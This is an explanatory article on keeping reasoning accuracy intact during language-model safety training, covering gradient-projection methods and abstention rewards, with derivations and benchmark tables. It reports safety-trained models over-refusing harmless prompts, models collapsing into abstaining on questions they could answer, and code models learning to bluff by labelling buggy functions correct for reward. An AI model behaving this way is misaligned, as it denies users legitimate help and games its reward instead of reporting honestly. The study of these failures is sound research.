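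Such conflicts occur in real models. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured the angles between gradients in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that the safety gradient mostly pointed against the gradients for mathematics and programming. The paper addressed the risk that harmless training on mathematics would weaken safety. But the inner product of two gradients is the same in either order, so a safety step at the same point would also tend to worsen mathematics and programming. The measurements don't show how much accuracy a model would lose, which also depends on the lengths of the gradients and the number of steps.

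### Deriving the SAVeR² projection

SAVeR² uses GRPO to train reasoning models on safety prompts and reasoning questions together. Sun, Liu and colleagues replace the safety gradient with the closest vector that does not oppose the correctness gradient:

$$\min_{\tilde g_s}\; \|\tilde g_s - g_s\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \langle \tilde g_s, g_r \rangle \ge 0$$

If the two gradients don't conflict, the closest such vector is $g_s$ itself. If they do, it lies on the boundary, where the inner product is exactly zero, and the shortest way to the boundary runs along $g_r$. So $\tilde g_s = g_s + \lambda g_r$ for some positive $\lambda$. Setting the inner product with $g_r$ to zero gives

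$$\langle g_s, g_r \rangle + \lambda \|g_r\|^2 = 0, \qquad \lambda = -\frac{\langle g_s, g_r \rangle}{\|g_r\|^2}$$

Without a conflict, this $\lambda$ is zero or negative, so a single formula covers both cases:

$$\tilde g_s = g_s + \max(0, \lambda)\, g_r$$

In the two-weight example, $\|g_r\|^2 = 2$ and $\lambda = 2/2 = 1$, so the projected gradient is (1, −3) + (1, 1) = (2, −2). Its inner product with (1, 1) is zero, so the step leaves correctness unchanged to first order. The step still improves safety, but a fifth more slowly, because its inner product with the original safety gradient falls from 10 to 8. The projection removes more of the safety step when the gradients oppose each other more directly, and removes all of it when they point in exactly opposite directions.

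The number $\lambda$ is again a Lagrange multiplier, but the trainer recalculates it at every step, so it doesn't build up. During a conflict, the projected step equals a weighted sum in which correctness has just enough weight to cancel the harm. SAVeR² then adds a constant multiple of the correctness gradient. With a constant of 1, the full step is (3, −1), which improves both objectives. The paper's pseudocode, however, applies only the projected safety gradient. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, the reasoning questions determined what to remove from each step but never trained the model directly.

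### Protecting the average question

The correctness gradient is an average over questions. Suppose question A has gradient (2, 0) and question B has gradient (0, 2), so the average is (1, 1). The table shows the effect of three steps as inner products.

| Step | Question A | Question B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety gradient, (1, −3) | +2 | −6 | −2 |
| Projected against the average, (2, −2) | +4 | −4 | 0 |
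| Projected against A alone, (1, −3) | +2 | −6 | −2 |

Projecting against the average leaves B with most of its loss, which a gain on A offsets. A floor on average accuracy has the same weakness.

The last row matters because SAVeR² selects its reasoning questions. At each step, it draws a set of candidates, estimates how strongly each one conflicts with the safety gradient, and keeps those that conflict least. Sun, Liu and colleagues do this to retain as much of the safety gradient as possible, because the projection removes more of it when the questions conflict more. In the example, SAVeR² could keep A and drop B. Because A doesn't conflict with the safety gradient, the projection would change nothing, and B would take the full loss. Adding the correctness gradient wouldn't help B either, because that gradient would be computed only from A. The selection therefore tends to drop the questions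 whose answers the safety step would harm most.

Questions that the model reliably answers correctly also have little influence, as with other correctness rewards under GRPO. SAVeR² discards the easiest tenth of its reasoning pool. It also samples only four responses per prompt, so a question that the model answers correctly 95% of the time adds nothing to the correctness gradient in 81% of groups.

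Sun, Liu and colleagues prove a bound on the reasoning performance that the model can lose over $T$ steps:

$$\text{loss of performance} \;\le\; \frac{L}{2}\left(\eta_0^2 \|d_0\|^2 + \eta_1^2 \|d_1\|^2 + \dots + \eta_{T-1}^2 \|d_{T-1}\|^2\right)$$

Here $L$ limits how quickly the gradient can change as the weights change, $\eta_t$ is the size of step $t$, and $d_t$ is its direction, which is the projected safety gradient plus the weighted correctness gradient. Projection removes the first-order harm, leaving only the effect of curvature, which depends on the square of the step size. Taking twice as many steps of half the size would halve the bound if the gradients kept the same length.

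The bound can't be converted into points of accuracy, because the paper gives no estimate of $L$. The proof also assumes that $g_r$ is the gradient of the whole reasoning objective. SAVeR² computes $g_r$ from a small batch that leaves out the most conflicting questions, so a step can satisfy the projection and still lower the whole objective, as in the last row of the table. The proof also covers only plain gradient steps. Common optimisers such as AdamW rescale the step for each weight separately, which can bring the conflict back. If an optimiser doubled the second coordinate of (2, −2), the inner product of the result, (2, −4), with (1, 1) would be −2 again.

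### Did SAVeR² eliminate the tax?

Sun, Liu and colleagues claim that the projection effectively eliminates the safety tax. In their main tests, they fine-tuned each of three DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models on 100 safety examples as a warm-up, without projection, and then trained it with GRPO for up to 160 steps. GPT-4o graded responses to harmful prompts on whether the reasoning identified the risk, whether the response was free of malicious content, whether the reasoning and the answer agreed, and whether the answer was useful. Mathematics and programming questions had verifiable rewards.

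The table compares SAVeR² with the original models and with GRPO using only one safety reward. All figures are percentages. The last column is the average of eight safety scores, where higher is safer. The paper gives this average as 65.80 for the original 14B model, but the model's eight scores average 60.80.

| Model | AIME24 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | HumanEval | MMLU | Average accuracy | Safety |
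|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, original | 30.00 | 79.80 | 13.25 | 65.24 | 41.41 | 45.94 | 30.98 |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 23.33 | 78.80 | 13.25 | 67.68 | 37.98 | 44.21 | 79.16 |
| 1.5B, SAVeR² | 33.33 | 77.80 | 13.86 | 71.95 | 40.02 | 47.39 | 82.66 |
| 7B, original | 56.67 | 92.80 | 39.76 | 89.63 | 48.62 | 65.50 | 44.03 |
| 7B, GRPO | 53.33 | 91.80 | 34.94 | 84.76 | 43.91 | 61.75 | 78.65 |
| 7B, SAVeR² | 56.67 | 93.06 | 33.73 | 90.24 | 50.41 | 64.82 | 92.80 |
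| 14B, original | 66.67 | 94.00 | 50.00 | 88.41 | 67.65 | 73.35 | 60.80 |
| 14B, GRPO | 66.67 | 92.80 | 49.40 | 89.02 | 64.55 | 72.49 | 82.07 |
| 14B, SAVeR² | 70.00 | 93.20 | 51.20 | 90.24 | 64.55 | 73.84 | 94.28 |

These are good results for such large gains in safety. Average accuracy rose for two models and fell by 0.68 points for the 7B model, and SAVeR² beat plain GRPO at every size. But the paper defines the tax as any drop in reasoning performance, so the 7B model's drop still counts as one.

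The models also lost more on some benchmarks than the averages show. The 7B model solved 66 of the 166 programming problems in LiveCodeBench before training and 56 afterwards, so it kept at most 85% of its correct solutions. The 14B model lost three points on MMLU, the same as with plain GRPO. Much of the 1.5B model's average gain came from solving 11 more problems on HumanEval, another programming test.

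Chance may explain some of the LiveCodeBench loss, since the test is small and the paper gives no error bars. But all seven safety-trained versions of the 7B model in the comparison scored below the original, so either safety training harmed programming each time or the original's score was high by chance. A supervised version, apparently the model after the warm-up, solved 58 problems. If it is that model, most of the loss came before the projection began, and projection alone could not have recovered it.

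Sun, Liu and colleagues also trained the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The model's overall score rose from 47.11 to 78.40 on Beyond Safe Answer (BSA), a benchmark for the safety of both reasoning and answers. Its MMLU accuracy fell from 86.63% to 85.29%, and they report no mathematics or programming scores for it. Qwen3-4B-Thinking solved two fewer problems on MATH-500. The 7B model's scores fell by 0.15 points on GDPval and 0.38 points on ProfBench, two tests of professional work.

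### What the ablations can tell

Each ablation removes one part of SAVeR² from the 7B model's training. The first three numeric columns are safety scores, and the last two are accuracy.

| Version | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | BSA | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SAVeR² | 99.57 | 98.40 | 78.01 | 93.06 | 33.73 |
| No projection | 98.93 | 97.20 | 68.66 | 90.60 | 32.53 |
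| No reasoning data | 98.29 | 99.20 | 61.92 | 90.60 | 30.13 |
| No safety-reasoning reward | 93.72 | 89.60 | 52.13 | 92.20 | 34.94 |
| No non-maliciousness reward | 78.17 | 66.40 | 46.07 | 90.60 | 34.34 |
| No consistency reward | 92.76 | 93.20 | 47.85 | 91.80 | 30.13 |

Without the projection, the model solved about 12 fewer problems on MATH-500 and two fewer on LiveCodeBench. Sun, Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the projection reduces the tax. The drops are consistent with that, but other changes affected the scores just as much. Removing the consistency reward, which only compares the safety reasoning with the answer, lowered the LiveCodeBench score by as much as removing all the reasoning data. Removing the non-maliciousness reward lowered the MATH-500 score by as much as removing the projection.

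The BSA column is also odd because the model scored nine points lower on safe reasoning without the projection, even though a projection can only shorten the safety gradient. The projection may have made training more stable, or the scores may vary by several points between runs. Training each version several times would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Harmless prompts the model stopped answering

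The largest drawback of SAVeR² was in refusals of harmless prompts. The table gives the percentage refused on three tests, with average safety on WildJailbreak and StrongREJECT for comparison. SAVeR² can add a reward, called the benign reward below, for recognising that an alarming-looking prompt is harmless and answering it helpfully.

| 7B model | XSTest | OKTest | FalseReject | Average refusals | Safety |
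|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 3 | 8 | 4.67 | 51.68 |
| SafeChain | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2.00 | 59.32 |
| STAR-1 | 30 | 24 | 51 | 35.00 | 94.26 |
| SAVeR², no benign reward | 42 | 36 | 65 | 47.67 | 98.99 |
| SAVeR², with benign reward | 10 | 18 | 39 | 22.33 | 96.05 |

The benign reward cut false refusals by more than half and reduced safety by about three points, which gave SAVeR² a better balance between the two than STAR-1. But the model still refused nearly five times as many harmless prompts as the original model did. It did worst on FalseReject, even though its harmless training prompts came from the same collection.

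The accuracy results also seem to come from the version without the benign reward, because its safety scores exactly match those of the model in the accuracy comparison. That version refused almost half of the harmless prompts. Sun, Liu and colleagues don't give accuracy scores for the version with fewer refusals, so their evidence for preserved reasoning comes from a different model than their evidence for reduced over-refusal.

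A projection computed from mathematics or programming problems does little to protect the answer to a harmless question about poisons, because few of those problems resemble harmful requests.

### Confining updates to a null space

Niu and colleagues' null-space constrained policy optimisation (NSPO) protects the model's existing computations on general text rather than using a correctness gradient.

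Much of a language model consists of layers that multiply an input vector $k$ by a weight matrix $W$. If safety training adds $\Delta$ to the matrix, the output becomes

$$(W + \Delta)k = Wk + \Delta k$$

The output stays the same if $\Delta k = 0$. NSPO tries to make this true for the inputs that general text produces, while leaving the layer free to respond differently to other inputs. It does this in four steps:

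1. Before safety training, the trainer runs 1,000 general examples through the model, drawn from common-sense, mathematics and programming data. At each layer, the trainer collects the input vectors as the columns of a matrix $K$.
2. The trainer computes $KK^\top$ and its eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a direction in the layer's input space, and its eigenvalue is the sum of the squared lengths of all the collected inputs along that direction.
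3. The trainer keeps the eigenvectors with eigenvalues of at most 0.0005, along which the general inputs have almost no length. These form the columns of a matrix $\hat U$, and the space they span is approximately the null space.
4. During GRPO, the trainer multiplies each layer's safety gradient by $\hat U \hat U^\top$, which removes everything outside that space.

For example, suppose a layer has two-dimensional inputs and every general input is a multiple of (1, 1). The null space consists of the multiples of (1, −1). If one row of the safety gradient is (1, −3), the projection changes it to (2, −2). For the general input (1, 1), this row adds 2 − 2 = 0 to the output. For a harmful prompt with the input (3, 1), it adds 6 − 2 = 4, so the model can still learn to respond differently.

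The arithmetic is the same as in the SAVeR² example, except that (1, 1) is now an input to a layer instead of a gradient. NSPO removes the update's effect on that input, whether that effect would have made the answer better or worse.

If every layer satisfied the condition exactly, the model's output on the sampled examples would not change. The first layer would produce the same output as before, so the second would receive the same inputs, and so on through the network. Niu and colleagues also prove that a small enough projected step does not worsen the safety objective. They don't show that the step must improve the objective, since the projection could remove the whole step if the null space were too small.

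The guarantee is weaker in practice because the kept eigenvalues are small but not zero. It also covers only the sampled inputs, so a question outside the 1,000 examples is protected only to the extent that its inputs point in the same directions as theirs.

Like a KL penalty, NSPO preserves wrong answers as well as right ones. But it doesn't need reference answers, so a trainer can use it to protect a model's answers on subjects for which nobody has compiled them.

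### Accuracy after NSPO

Niu and colleagues trained two models on about 11,000 safety prompts, using the safety classifier Llama-Guard-4-12B to supply the reward. The figures are percentages from the tests used in the group's rerun of Safe RLHF, plus OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems in mathematics and physics.

| Test | Llama3-8B, before | After NSPO | Qwen2.5-7B, before | After NSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
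| MMLU | 63.79 | 63.64 | 71.71 | 71.74 |
| SuperGPQA | 23.18 | 22.47 | 27.72 | 27.68 |
| AlpacaEval | 96.15 | 93.23 | 94.35 | 94.33 |
| GSM8K | 75.44 | 76.42 | 81.65 | 81.96 |
| MATH | 27.55 | 27.10 | 74.80 | 75.05 |
| OlympiadBench | 5.70 | 5.00 | 37.80 | 39.00 |
| LiveCodeBench | 13.37 | 13.43 | 24.07 | 24.05 |
| Attack success | 7.7 | 3.1 | 10.7 | 3.2 |

Average accuracy barely changed. No score fell by more than 0.71 points except Llama's on AlpacaEval, which fell by 2.92 points, although the paper's text gives the largest drop as 2.67%. AlpacaEval has no answer key, so Llama's lower score doesn't necessarily mean that the model lost correct answers.

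W-DOOR, which trains the model to refuse while unlearning harmful responses, made Qwen almost as safe as NSPO did, with an average attack success rate of 3.8%, but cut its MATH score from 74.80% to 37.15%. This drop and the losses under Safe RLHF show that the models could have lost much more accuracy than they did with NSPO. BFPO preserved accuracy about as well as NSPO by training on a mixture of safety and general data. It scored higher than NSPO on six of the seven general tests for Llama and four for Qwen, but attacks still succeeded 6.7% of the time on Llama and 8.0% on Qwen.

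NSPO had an easier task than SAVeR². Both models in the NSPO experiments had already had safety training and resisted most attacks, whereas the 7B model in the SAVeR² experiments began with a safety average of 44%. NSPO might reduce accuracy more on a model that needed a larger change. Niu and colleagues don't report over-refusal results either.

One of the paper's printed samples shows a loss that these tests could miss. Asked for a misleading post about Pearl Harbor, the NSPO-trained Qwen model wrote it and added a correction, which stated that there were "no clear indications of an imminent attack" and then referred to significant intelligence failures. A single sample can't establish a pattern, but it is a reason to test history and other sensitive factual subjects as well as mathematics.

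### NSPO compared with a KL penalty

Niu and colleagues compared NSPO with GRPO, run with and without a KL penalty, to test whether projection works better than staying close to the reference model. GRPO without the penalty made the models safe but greatly reduced their general ability, and adding the penalty preserved more ability but removed much of the safety gain. NSPO did well on both safety and general ability.

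This fits how the methods differ. A KL penalty computed on safety prompts resists the change in behavior that the trainer wants, while a null-space projection allows that change wherever it doesn't affect the sampled general inputs. In a visual comparison of the models' internal activations, NSPO moved those for safety prompts further than GRPO with the penalty did, while both methods moved those for general prompts by a similarly small amount.

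The comparison is weaker evidence about KL penalties in general. Niu and colleagues report it only in a chart, give the penalty's weight as 0.1 in one place and 0.001 in another, and don't vary it. A fair comparison would try a range of weights and compute the penalty on general prompts too, as Lee and colleagues did for a small Qwen model.

NSPO adds little time to each training step. On Llama, a step took 84.8 seconds, compared with 81.2 for GRPO without a KL penalty and 108.5 with one. The penalty requires computing the reference model's probabilities for every response, whereas NSPO computes its projection matrices once, before training.

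### Protecting more examples

Each further general example can add directions to the protected space but can't remove any, so the null space either shrinks or stays the same. If it shrinks, safety training has less room. Niu and colleagues report that as they increased the sample from 500 to 2,000 examples, general performance improved and safety declined.

Their detailed results for Qwen are less regular. The table averages seven general tests, including AlpacaEval, and six safety tests.

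| General examples | General score | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None (before safety training) | 58.9 | 9.3 |
| 512 | 58.8 | 4.1 |
| 1,024 | 59.3 | 4.9 |
| 1,536 | 59.4 | 4.8 |
| 2,048 | 59.2 | 4.5 |

Doubling the sample from 512 to 1,024 examples raised the general score by about half a point and attack success by 0.8 points. Attack success fell slightly with larger samples, but neither measure changed much, possibly because the first thousand examples already cover most of the directions that these tests use.

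The subject of the examples also mattered less than one might expect. Qwen scored 83.17% on GSM8K with programming examples alone and 83.09% with the mixture. Mathematics and programming may produce inputs in many of the same directions, or this model's arithmetic may have been at little risk. Testing rare facts, with some deliberately protected and others deliberately left out, would show more clearly how far the protection extends.

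### Other projection methods

Sun, Zhang and colleagues also use gradients, but they compute a separate one for each of several general datasets, covering areas such as reasoning, programming and truthfulness. Their method, orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment (OGPSA), removes the part of the safety gradient that lies in the space these gradients span:

$$\tilde g_s = g_s - U U^\top g_s$$

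The columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span this space. The trainer recomputes them every few steps because the gradients change as the model changes.

OGPSA protects each dataset separately, so to first order, a gain in mathematics can't offset a loss in truthfulness. If questions A and B were separate datasets in the two-weight example, their gradients would span the whole space and no safety step would be left. A model with billions of weights has far more directions left for a safety step. OGPSA also removes the part of a safety step that would have helped correctness. If the safety gradient were (3, 1), which partly aligns with a correctness gradient of (1, 1), SAVeR² would leave it unchanged and OGPSA would reduce it to (1, −1).

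The main results for OGPSA combine safety, factual knowledge, instruction following and robustness into one average, which could rise even if the model lost correct answers. Sun, Zhang and colleagues applied OGPSA to supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average gain was 42.74% with OGPSA and 33.98% without it. For Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, it was 32.98% with OGPSA and 19.74% without it.

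The idea predates language-model safety. *Training Data Selection with Gradient Orthogonality for Efficient Domain Adaptation* (2026) traces it to GEM, a 2017 method for learning tasks in sequence, and to PCGrad, a 2020 method that takes two conflicting gradients and removes from each the part that opposes the other. The paper objects that computing reference gradients at every step often doubles or triples the compute needed for training. Instead, it proposes selecting training data whose gradients don't conflict. The objection applies less to OGPSA, which computes reference gradients only periodically, and hardly at all to NSPO.

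*NeuronGuard* (2026), which protects safety while a user fine-tunes a model for a task, chooses at random which of two conflicting gradients to project. Neither gradient is always the one changed, but this doesn't guarantee that every step helps both objectives. In the two-weight example, projecting the correctness gradient against the safety gradient gives (1.2, 0.4). Adding the original safety gradient gives a step of (2.2, −2.6). The inner product of this step with the correctness gradient (1, 1) is −0.4, so correctness still falls, though by less than the 2 it would lose under the safety gradient alone. A trainer who wants to preserve correct answers should therefore project the safety gradient every time, as SAVeR² does.

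The results above come from the developers of NSPO and SAVeR², but a separate test of PCGrad also supports the general approach. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) used PCGrad in safety training restricted to selected attention heads, the components that let a model combine information from different words. Without PCGrad, a Mistral model trained on the heads judged most likely to damage general ability scored 27.78% on MMLU, close to the 25% expected from guessing. With PCGrad, it scored 51.43%. Training safer heads with PCGrad gave 53.46%, and across the models tested this combination preserved general ability better than applying PCGrad to the whole model. Choosing which weights to train may therefore protect answers that projection alone would not.

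## Teaching a model to abstain without losing what it knows

Penalties, floors and projections all treat a lost correct answer as damage. Training a model to say "I don't know" deliberately gives up some correct answers, because a model that is unsure is still sometimes right. This trade-off arises when a question has an answer that the model may not know. When abstaining is itself the correct reply, such as "unknown" in some bias tests, trainers can reward it like any other correct answer.

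### How the reward decides which answers to give up

Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer earns $-c$. If the model's answer is right with probability $p$, answering earns on average

$$p - c(1-p)$$

This is more than zero, and so better than abstaining, when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%. An ordinary accuracy reward has no penalty, so any guess is worth making. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trace this threshold rule to a 1970 paper by Chow on when a recognition system should decline to decide.

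For example, a model might have a 0.9 probability of answering each of 60 questions correctly and a 0.4 probability for each of another 40. The table shows the expected results of the best policy for three penalties.

| Penalty $c$ | Answer when $p$ is above | Right | Wrong | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 54 | 6 | 40 |
| 10 | 91% | 0 | 0 | 100 |

At $c = 1$, abstaining on the 40 harder questions avoids 24 wrong answers and gives up 16 right ones, which raises the total reward from 70 − 30 = 40 to 54 − 6 = 48. Ordinary accuracy falls from 70% to 54%, although forced-answer accuracy would still be 70%. At $c = 10$, the best policy abstains even on questions that the model gets right nine times out of ten.

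The trainer chooses which correct answers to give up by setting $c$. The best policy gives up only the least reliable ones. In practice, training may also lose more reliable answers if the model can't tell which questions it answers reliably, or if learning to abstain on one question makes it abstain on others.

### TruthRL

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained with GRPO on this reward, with $c = 1$. Within a group of responses, an abstention scores above the average whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones. In a group with one right answer, one abstention and six wrong answers, the mean reward is −0.63, so GRPO reinforces both the right answer and the abstention. With four right answers, two abstentions and two wrong answers, the mean is +0.25, and GRPO discourages the abstentions. When Wei and colleagues trained another version with a binary reward, which gives −1 to both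 abstentions and wrong answers, its abstentions soon fell to almost zero.

The researchers trained Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on factual questions from the CRAG benchmark. They tested them on CRAG, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps. The models answered either from memory or with retrieved documents. The table gives percentages before and after training.

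| Test | Llama: right | Llama: wrong | Llama: abstained | Qwen: right | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG, memory | 40.1 → 38.7 | 44.5 → 16.3 | 15.4 → 45.0 | 30.6 → 24.9 | 48.1 → 8.7 | 21.3 → 66.4 |
| Natural Questions, memory | 43.9 → 43.8 | 49.2 → 30.9 | 6.9 → 25.3 | 27.7 → 23.5 | 60.1 → 25.0 | 12.2 → 51.5 |
| HotpotQA, memory | 34.0 → 33.2 | 53.9 → 18.9 | 12.1 → 47.9 | 24.6 → 22.5 | 60.7 → 12.7 | 14.7 → 64.8 |
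| MuSiQue, memory | 10.5 → 8.2 | 64.7 → 16.0 | 24.8 → 75.8 | 7.9 → 3.6 | 76.7 → 5.3 | 15.4 → 91.1 |
| CRAG, documents | 48.8 → 56.6 | 43.5 → 19.4 | 7.7 → 24.0 | 49.0 → 50.4 | 38.4 → 17.3 | 12.6 → 32.3 |
| Natural Questions, documents | 44.9 → 53.7 | 50.7 → 24.9 | 4.4 → 21.4 | 50.1 → 47.6 | 41.1 → 21.2 | 8.8 → 31.2 |
| HotpotQA, documents | 44.6 → 52.3 | 49.0 → 14.9 | 6.4 → 32.8 | 43.8 → 43.9 | 43.6 → 10.7 | 12.6 → 45.4 |
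| MuSiQue, documents | 12.5 → 15.0 | 73.0 → 15.9 | 14.5 → 69.1 | 11.5 → 8.4 | 62.8 → 9.0 | 25.7 → 82.6 |

Wrong answers fell sharply in every case. Llama lost at most 2.3 points of accuracy when answering from memory and gained accuracy on every test with documents. Qwen lost between two and six points when answering from memory, and on MuSiQue it gave fewer than half as many right answers as before.

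Comparing the TruthRL models with the original models understates how many correct answers are lost to abstaining, because the training also taught the models to answer better. Averaged over the four tests, the versions trained with the binary reward were 6 to 10 percentage points more accurate than the TruthRL versions. With documents, for example, the binary version of Llama was right 52.2% of the time and the TruthRL version 44.4%. But the binary version was also wrong 47.7% of the time, compared with 18.8% for TruthRL. The main results don't include forced-answer accuracy, so they can't show how many of Qwen's missing answers the model still knew.

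Wei and colleagues also changed the reward for abstaining, which moves the threshold. The results below are for Llama on CRAG with documents.

| Reward for abstaining | Answer when $p$ is above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

Raising the reward from 0 to 0.5 removed 6.1 points of right answers and 3.6 points of wrong ones. The extra abstentions replaced answers that were right about 63% of the time, which is between the two thresholds, as the theory predicts. Raising it from −0.5 to 0 replaced answers that were right only about 13% of the time, whereas the theory predicts between 25% and 50%. Each row comes from a separate training run, so chance may account for some of the difference between this result and the prediction.

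After learning to abstain, Llama did so on only 2.7% of GSM8K arithmetic problems, and its accuracy rose from 83.0% to 84.6%. R-Tuning, an older supervised method, samples 256 answers to each training question, relabels the question "I don't know" if none is right, and fine-tunes the model on the result. After R-Tuning on factual questions, by contrast, the model abstained on 91.3% of GSM8K problems and solved only 2.4%.

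### When abstention spreads to known answers

The threshold applies to each question separately, but the model uses the same weights for every question and can abstain on any of them with the same few words. To test how closely training follows the threshold, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on GSM8K for 100 steps with several penalties for wrong answers. Before training, the model abstained on 2% of the held-out problems and was right on 70.1% of those it answered.

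| Penalty $c$ | Answer when $p$ is above | Abstentions after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.38 | 90% | 99% or more (two runs) |

With the two smaller penalties, the model still answered most of the problems where abstaining would have earned a higher reward. With the largest penalty, it abstained on almost everything, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. The best policy would have kept answering most of those problems.

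The model's average accuracy seems to have mattered more than its accuracy on each problem. At an average accuracy of 70.1%, the model scores higher by abstaining than by answering once the penalty exceeds 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34. A penalty of 2.93 is slightly above that, so abstaining scored higher at first. But training also improved the model's answers, and its accuracy when it answered passed 75% within 40 steps, so it kept answering. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race between better answers and the replies that replace them. At a penalty of 9.38, accuracy reached only 77% in one run and 80% in the other, short of the 90% needed, and the model stopped answering. With one or two runs per penalty, the exact switching point is uncertain.

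Their main subject is bluffing, which has the same structure. A model has to judge whether a Python function is correct. If it reports a bug, it must also give an input on which the function fails, and a program can check this. No test can confirm that a function is correct, so the reward pays a fixed amount $b$ for the verdict "correct", even on a buggy function. A bug report with a valid input earns $r$. If the model finds a valid input with probability $p$, reporting the bug pays more than bluffing when

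$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

Adding $c$ to every reward puts abstention in the same form. "I don't know" then always earns $c$, a right answer earns $1 + c$, and the condition becomes the threshold above.

Bottman and Oblomkov trained two code models at several values of this ratio. Before training, both models recognised about 65% of buggy functions. At a ratio of 0.95, the share fell to 3% or less, because the models had learned to label almost everything correct. At a ratio of 3, they recognised about 90% of the buggy functions but labelled only 45% and 52% of the correct functions correct, down from 80% and 74%. At a ratio of 2, they did about as well on correct functions as before training. A large reward for one honest reply can therefore reduce correct answers on other questions, because each update on a buggy function also changes the model's output on correct ones.

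### The abstention trap

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar collapse with the TruthRL reward, even though its penalty is only 1. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer Natural Questions from memory. Most groups that mixed abstentions with other responses contained wrong answers but no right ones. In such a group, abstaining always scores above the average. The model therefore learned to abstain early in training, before it learned to answer better, and its accuracy fell. With 64 questions per batch, it soon abstained on every question, which left GRPO with no training signal.

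Their remedy, KARL, sets the reward for abstaining according to whether the model seems able to answer the question:

| Responses in the group | Right answer | Abstention | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one is right | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| None is right | – | +1 | −1 |

Training has two stages. In the first, half of the questions use the KARL reward and the other half use a simple reward that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Under the simple reward, a group containing only abstentions and wrong answers doesn't change the weights, so training pushes the model less strongly toward abstaining. In the second stage, all questions use the KARL reward.

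This also lowers the threshold. Suppose the model samples eight responses to a question and seven of them attempt an answer. If the eighth abstains, it earns +1 if all seven are wrong and −1 otherwise, so on average it earns $2(1-p)^7 - 1$. If it attempts an answer, it earns $2p - 1$ on average. Attempting is better when $p > (1-p)^7$, which is true when $p$ is above about 20%. Under this reward, the model in the 100-question example should keep answering all 100.

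Gao and colleagues trained models with each of the two rewards on Natural Questions and also tested them on TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions) and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions). The figures are percentages, and the remainder in each case is abstentions.

| Model and test | Right: before | TruthRL reward | KARL | Wrong: before | TruthRL reward | KARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
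| Llama, Natural Questions | 38.7 | 34.9 | 42.7 | 55.3 | 11.5 | 16.7 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 71.6 | 61.4 | 67.9 | 27.1 | 6.3 | 8.6 |
| Llama, BioASQ | 55.8 | 39.0 | 57.7 | 43.9 | 4.0 | 9.5 |
| Llama, ARC-Challenge | 81.7 | 71.9 | 80.0 | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen, Natural Questions | 23.0 | 11.9 | 26.3 | 44.5 | 5.1 | 24.2 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 49.7 | 39.2 | 51.7 | 33.3 | 8.6 | 17.4 |
| Qwen, BioASQ | 43.2 | 25.2 | 43.0 | 35.0 | 7.0 | 21.8 |
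| Qwen, ARC-Challenge | 88.0 | 83.6 | 87.2 | 11.1 | 8.2 | 10.5 |

KARL kept accuracy within four points of its starting level or raised it, but it left more wrong answers than the TruthRL reward did on every test. A lower threshold for answering would alone produce that pattern. But KARL also scored higher on right answers minus wrong ones, the TruthRL reward's measure, in every row of the eight except Qwen on Natural Questions. The models trained with the TruthRL reward had therefore given up more right answers than that reward justified, which supports the account of a trap.

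The size of the problem depends on the training setup. When Wei and colleagues trained the same Llama model with the same reward on CRAG, its accuracy on Natural Questions stayed at about 44%. In the KARL experiments, the reward also affected reasoning, slightly raising Llama's accuracy on GSM8K but lowering it from 64.3% to 53.4% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. With KARL, Llama's accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard was 62.5%.

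The first stage of KARL needs both rewards. With the KARL reward alone from the start, Llama's accuracy on Natural Questions was 36.0%. With the simple reward alone in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining, and the second stage could not bring abstentions back because the model never sampled one. Bottman and Oblomkov's analysis led them to a similar schedule, in which they train first with a high payoff for checked answers and reduce it once the model's success rate has risen. On the harder of their two logic tasks, a model trained this way gave the honest verdict 78% to 82% of the time at the end, compared with 20% to 47% for models trained at the lower payoff from the start.

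### Adjusting abstentions after normalisation

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, keep the TruthRL reward but adjust the advantage of each abstention. Let $\hat p$ be the share of right answers among the responses that attempt one. After GRPO has normalised the rewards, they add

$$1 - 2\hat p$$

to the advantage of every abstention. If two attempts are right and four are wrong, $\hat p$ is one third, and each abstention gains a further 0.33. If most attempts are right, abstentions lose. Making the change after normalisation leaves the advantages of right and wrong answers alone. When Pan and colleagues put the same adjustment into the reward, it raised the group average on hard questions and so weakened the reinforcement of the few right answers. Average accuracy was 0.76 points lower than with the TruthRL reward.

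The adjustment doesn't move the 50% threshold, because it adds to the push that the reward already gives on each side. In a group with no right answers, it adds the maximum of 1 to every abstention, which strengthens the push that Gao and colleagues blame for the trap.

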